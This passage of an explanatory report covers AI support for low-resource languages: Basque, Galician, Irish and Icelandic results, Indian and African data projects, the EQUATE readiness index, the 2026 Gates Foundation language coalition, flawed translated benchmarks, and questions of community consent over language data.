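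Basque shows how collected text can stay useful after the models trained on it are replaced. The Latxa team continued training Meta's Llama 2 on Basque. Later in 2024, *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* presented a Basque model built on the newer Llama 3.1. With 8 billion weights, it competed with the 70-billion-weight Latxa on 5 of 12 Basque tests. Basque developers had benefited from Meta's progress within months, as you would expect if most of the work in Basque has to be done only once. But scores in Basque were still about 13 points below those in English.

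For Galician, the clearest before-and-after figure is the amount of recorded speech on Common Voice, a public collection. It rose from 18 to 367 hours, by the project's own account in CiTIUS's *Galician is at the forefront of smart technologies through the Nós-ILENIA Project*. This twentyfold increase in material for speech software doesn't measure how well any software understands Galician.

By 2022, Icelandic, Basque, Catalan and Galician had moved up relative to some other languages. *Language Reports* (Giagkou, 2022) placed them among the best-supported languages without official EU status. Irish and Maltese, which have that status, had the least support of the EU's official languages. However, the comparison counts entries in a catalogue of more than 11,000 tools and datasets, and funded projects have good reason to register everything they make, which may inflate the counts for their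 languages. According to STOA (2022), the European Parliament's science and technology panel, English had meanwhile increased its lead over French, German and Spanish since 2012. A small language can evidently move up relative to others while English's lead over all of them grows.

AI models have also improved in Irish recently. In 2026, Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Irish than any earlier Claude model tested. But Google's small Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, so a model that is better in English isn't always better in Irish. People choosing a model for an Irish school would need a public test to know this.

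### India and Africa

The largest projects outside Europe have published more about the data they will collect than about what that data has improved. Google is funding Project Vaani to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). That is about 36 times as much as Iceland's volunteers had recorded by May 2022. Even if people transcribed all of it, at 150 words a minute it would come to 1.35 billion words, less than a tenth of the Catalan collection. Vaani should therefore improve speech recognition much more than chatbots' written Odia or Santali.

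India has one measured gain, in tokenisation. Sarvam's tokeniser splits Odia into far fewer tokens than GPT-4o's does. But Sarvam is a private company, and this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from public support rather than the company's own investment.

In Africa, the closest thing to a before-and-after case is Ghana NLP. Its founder says the group's published Twi data was used in Meta's translation model. The group's known support from Google is tiny compared with Iceland's budget. A small project can apparently get a language included, though the translations may not be good.

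### Choosing where to spend

These European successes may not carry over to poorer places. In 2020, 98% of Icelandic households had internet access, so a lack of data and software was probably Icelandic's main obstacle. To find promising languages elsewhere, Occhini and colleagues built EQUATE, an index of how ready 6,003 languages are for AI. It combines 29 features in three dimensions: AI resources (such as web text), digital infrastructure (such as home internet), and social and economic conditions (such as literacy).

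The team first rescales each continuous feature to between 0.01 and 1, often after taking logarithms so that English doesn't squash every other language towards zero. It then takes a weighted geometric mean within each dimension, and combines the three results like this:

readiness = (AI resources × infrastructure × social conditions)^(1/3) × penalties

The penalties apply to languages that lack a yes-or-no feature, such as a Bible translation. Lacking a feature with a weight of 0.2 reduces a language's score by a fifth.

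A geometric mean multiplies the values instead of adding them, so one weak dimension pulls down the whole score. Here are two invented languages with no penalties:

| | Language P | Language Q |
|---|---|---|
| AI resources | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Digital infrastructure | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Social conditions | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Q has excellent internet access but almost no text, and the access can't make up for the lack of text. Raising its AI resources by 0.05 would lift its score from 0.29 to 0.37, while the same rise in infrastructure would lift it only to 0.30. A funder who trusted the index would therefore pay for text in Q rather than faster broadband.

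The weights come from two surveys in which experts ranked the features, one on AI resources and the other on infrastructure and social conditions. The team recruited 30 people for each, but the published tables list 28 and 20 respondents. Only one person on each list worked in Africa, although most of the languages the index identifies are spoken in Africa and Asia.

By this measure, more than a thousand languages that AI doesn't yet serve well have the foundations for AI. Of these, 597 have fewer than three models. If the index is right, a one-time investment should achieve the most in these 597 languages. A funder with enough money for 50 of them could test this by choosing the 50 at random and comparing them with the other 547 five years later. Because the choice would be random, the comparison would also show whether a first investment attracts more investment, which the model counts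 on Hugging Face can't show.

Occhini and colleagues caution that a high score shows only that AI is feasible in a language, not that its speakers want it. They think the only adequate way to find out is to work directly with the speakers.

### The September 2026 coalition

The biggest new attempt to change languages' positions began on September 21, 2026, when 60 organisations signed a joint commitment organised by the Gates Foundation. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, India's public translation service Bhashini and Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer was among the first to sign, although small teams often adapt those companies' open models.

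The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) sets a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories plan to work on open data, tests of progress, models and applications, and safe use. They plan to settle the coalition's structure, governance and detailed programme of work in the coming year.

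*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the Gates Foundation text they signed, names no budget, list of languages or score that a model must reach. It states that "the barrier is no longer the technology" and that supporting more languages needs no breakthrough. This is close to the view that the barrier is a one-time cost, though the text adds that electricity, internet connections and cheap devices also matter.

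The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but that money is for health, education and farming as a whole. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill gaps. CODI (2026), a signatory and coalition for a multilingual internet, warns that scale "only matters if it's matched by follow-through" and wants developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

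A target that counts people favours big languages. Bengali, with roughly 285 million speakers, adds as much to the total as 285 languages with a million speakers each. The signatories could come close to 3.4 billion by improving several dozen large languages, which companies might have served anyway as costs fell. To measure what the coalition added, someone would have to record now which improvements its members had already planned. Vaani, for example, was under way before the launch, and Anthropic published its high Yoruba scores in November, only two months after the launch.

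"Able to use" could also mean very little. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for coverage figures that include languages a model handles badly. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Her statement is compatible with excellent exam scores in Yoruba, since there are many other African languages and an exam doesn't test conversation.

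Even a coalition that wants accurate measurements may have trouble getting them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from twelve Icelandic tests. None of the 250 questions sampled from a machine-translated common-sense test were valid, and under 10% of a small sample from a machine-translated MMLU were. The sample from a test that people had translated and adapted had no severely flawed questions. In a reading test supposedly translated by humans, one answer option used the Icelandic word for the bird instead of the country Turkey. If such errors occur in a language with a well-funded research community, they can easily occur in Wolaytta.

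### Consent and control of data

Iceland's volunteers chose to record their voices for their own government's programme, unlike most people whose writing ends up in a web dataset. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that scraping text from the internet was AI's "original sin". Her organisation, which signed the commitment, gives communities a place to share language data on their own terms.

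The coalition promises open data for every developer and respect for privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's control over its own data). These aims can conflict. Suppose speakers of a small language record 1,000 hours of stories and release them under a fully open licence. A local health service can use the recordings for free, but so can a foreign company whose product is disliked by the speakers, who can't take back the copies. A licence that bars the company would give the speakers more control, but the recordings would no longer be open to everyone, and developers might skip the language.

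Individual consent isn't enough, because a storyteller may agree to record a story that others in the community think should stay private. The UN's declaration on Indigenous rights, which Occhini and colleagues cite, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to use, develop and pass on their languages. A community could exercise that right by building a chatbot, or by choosing to spend the money on teachers instead.
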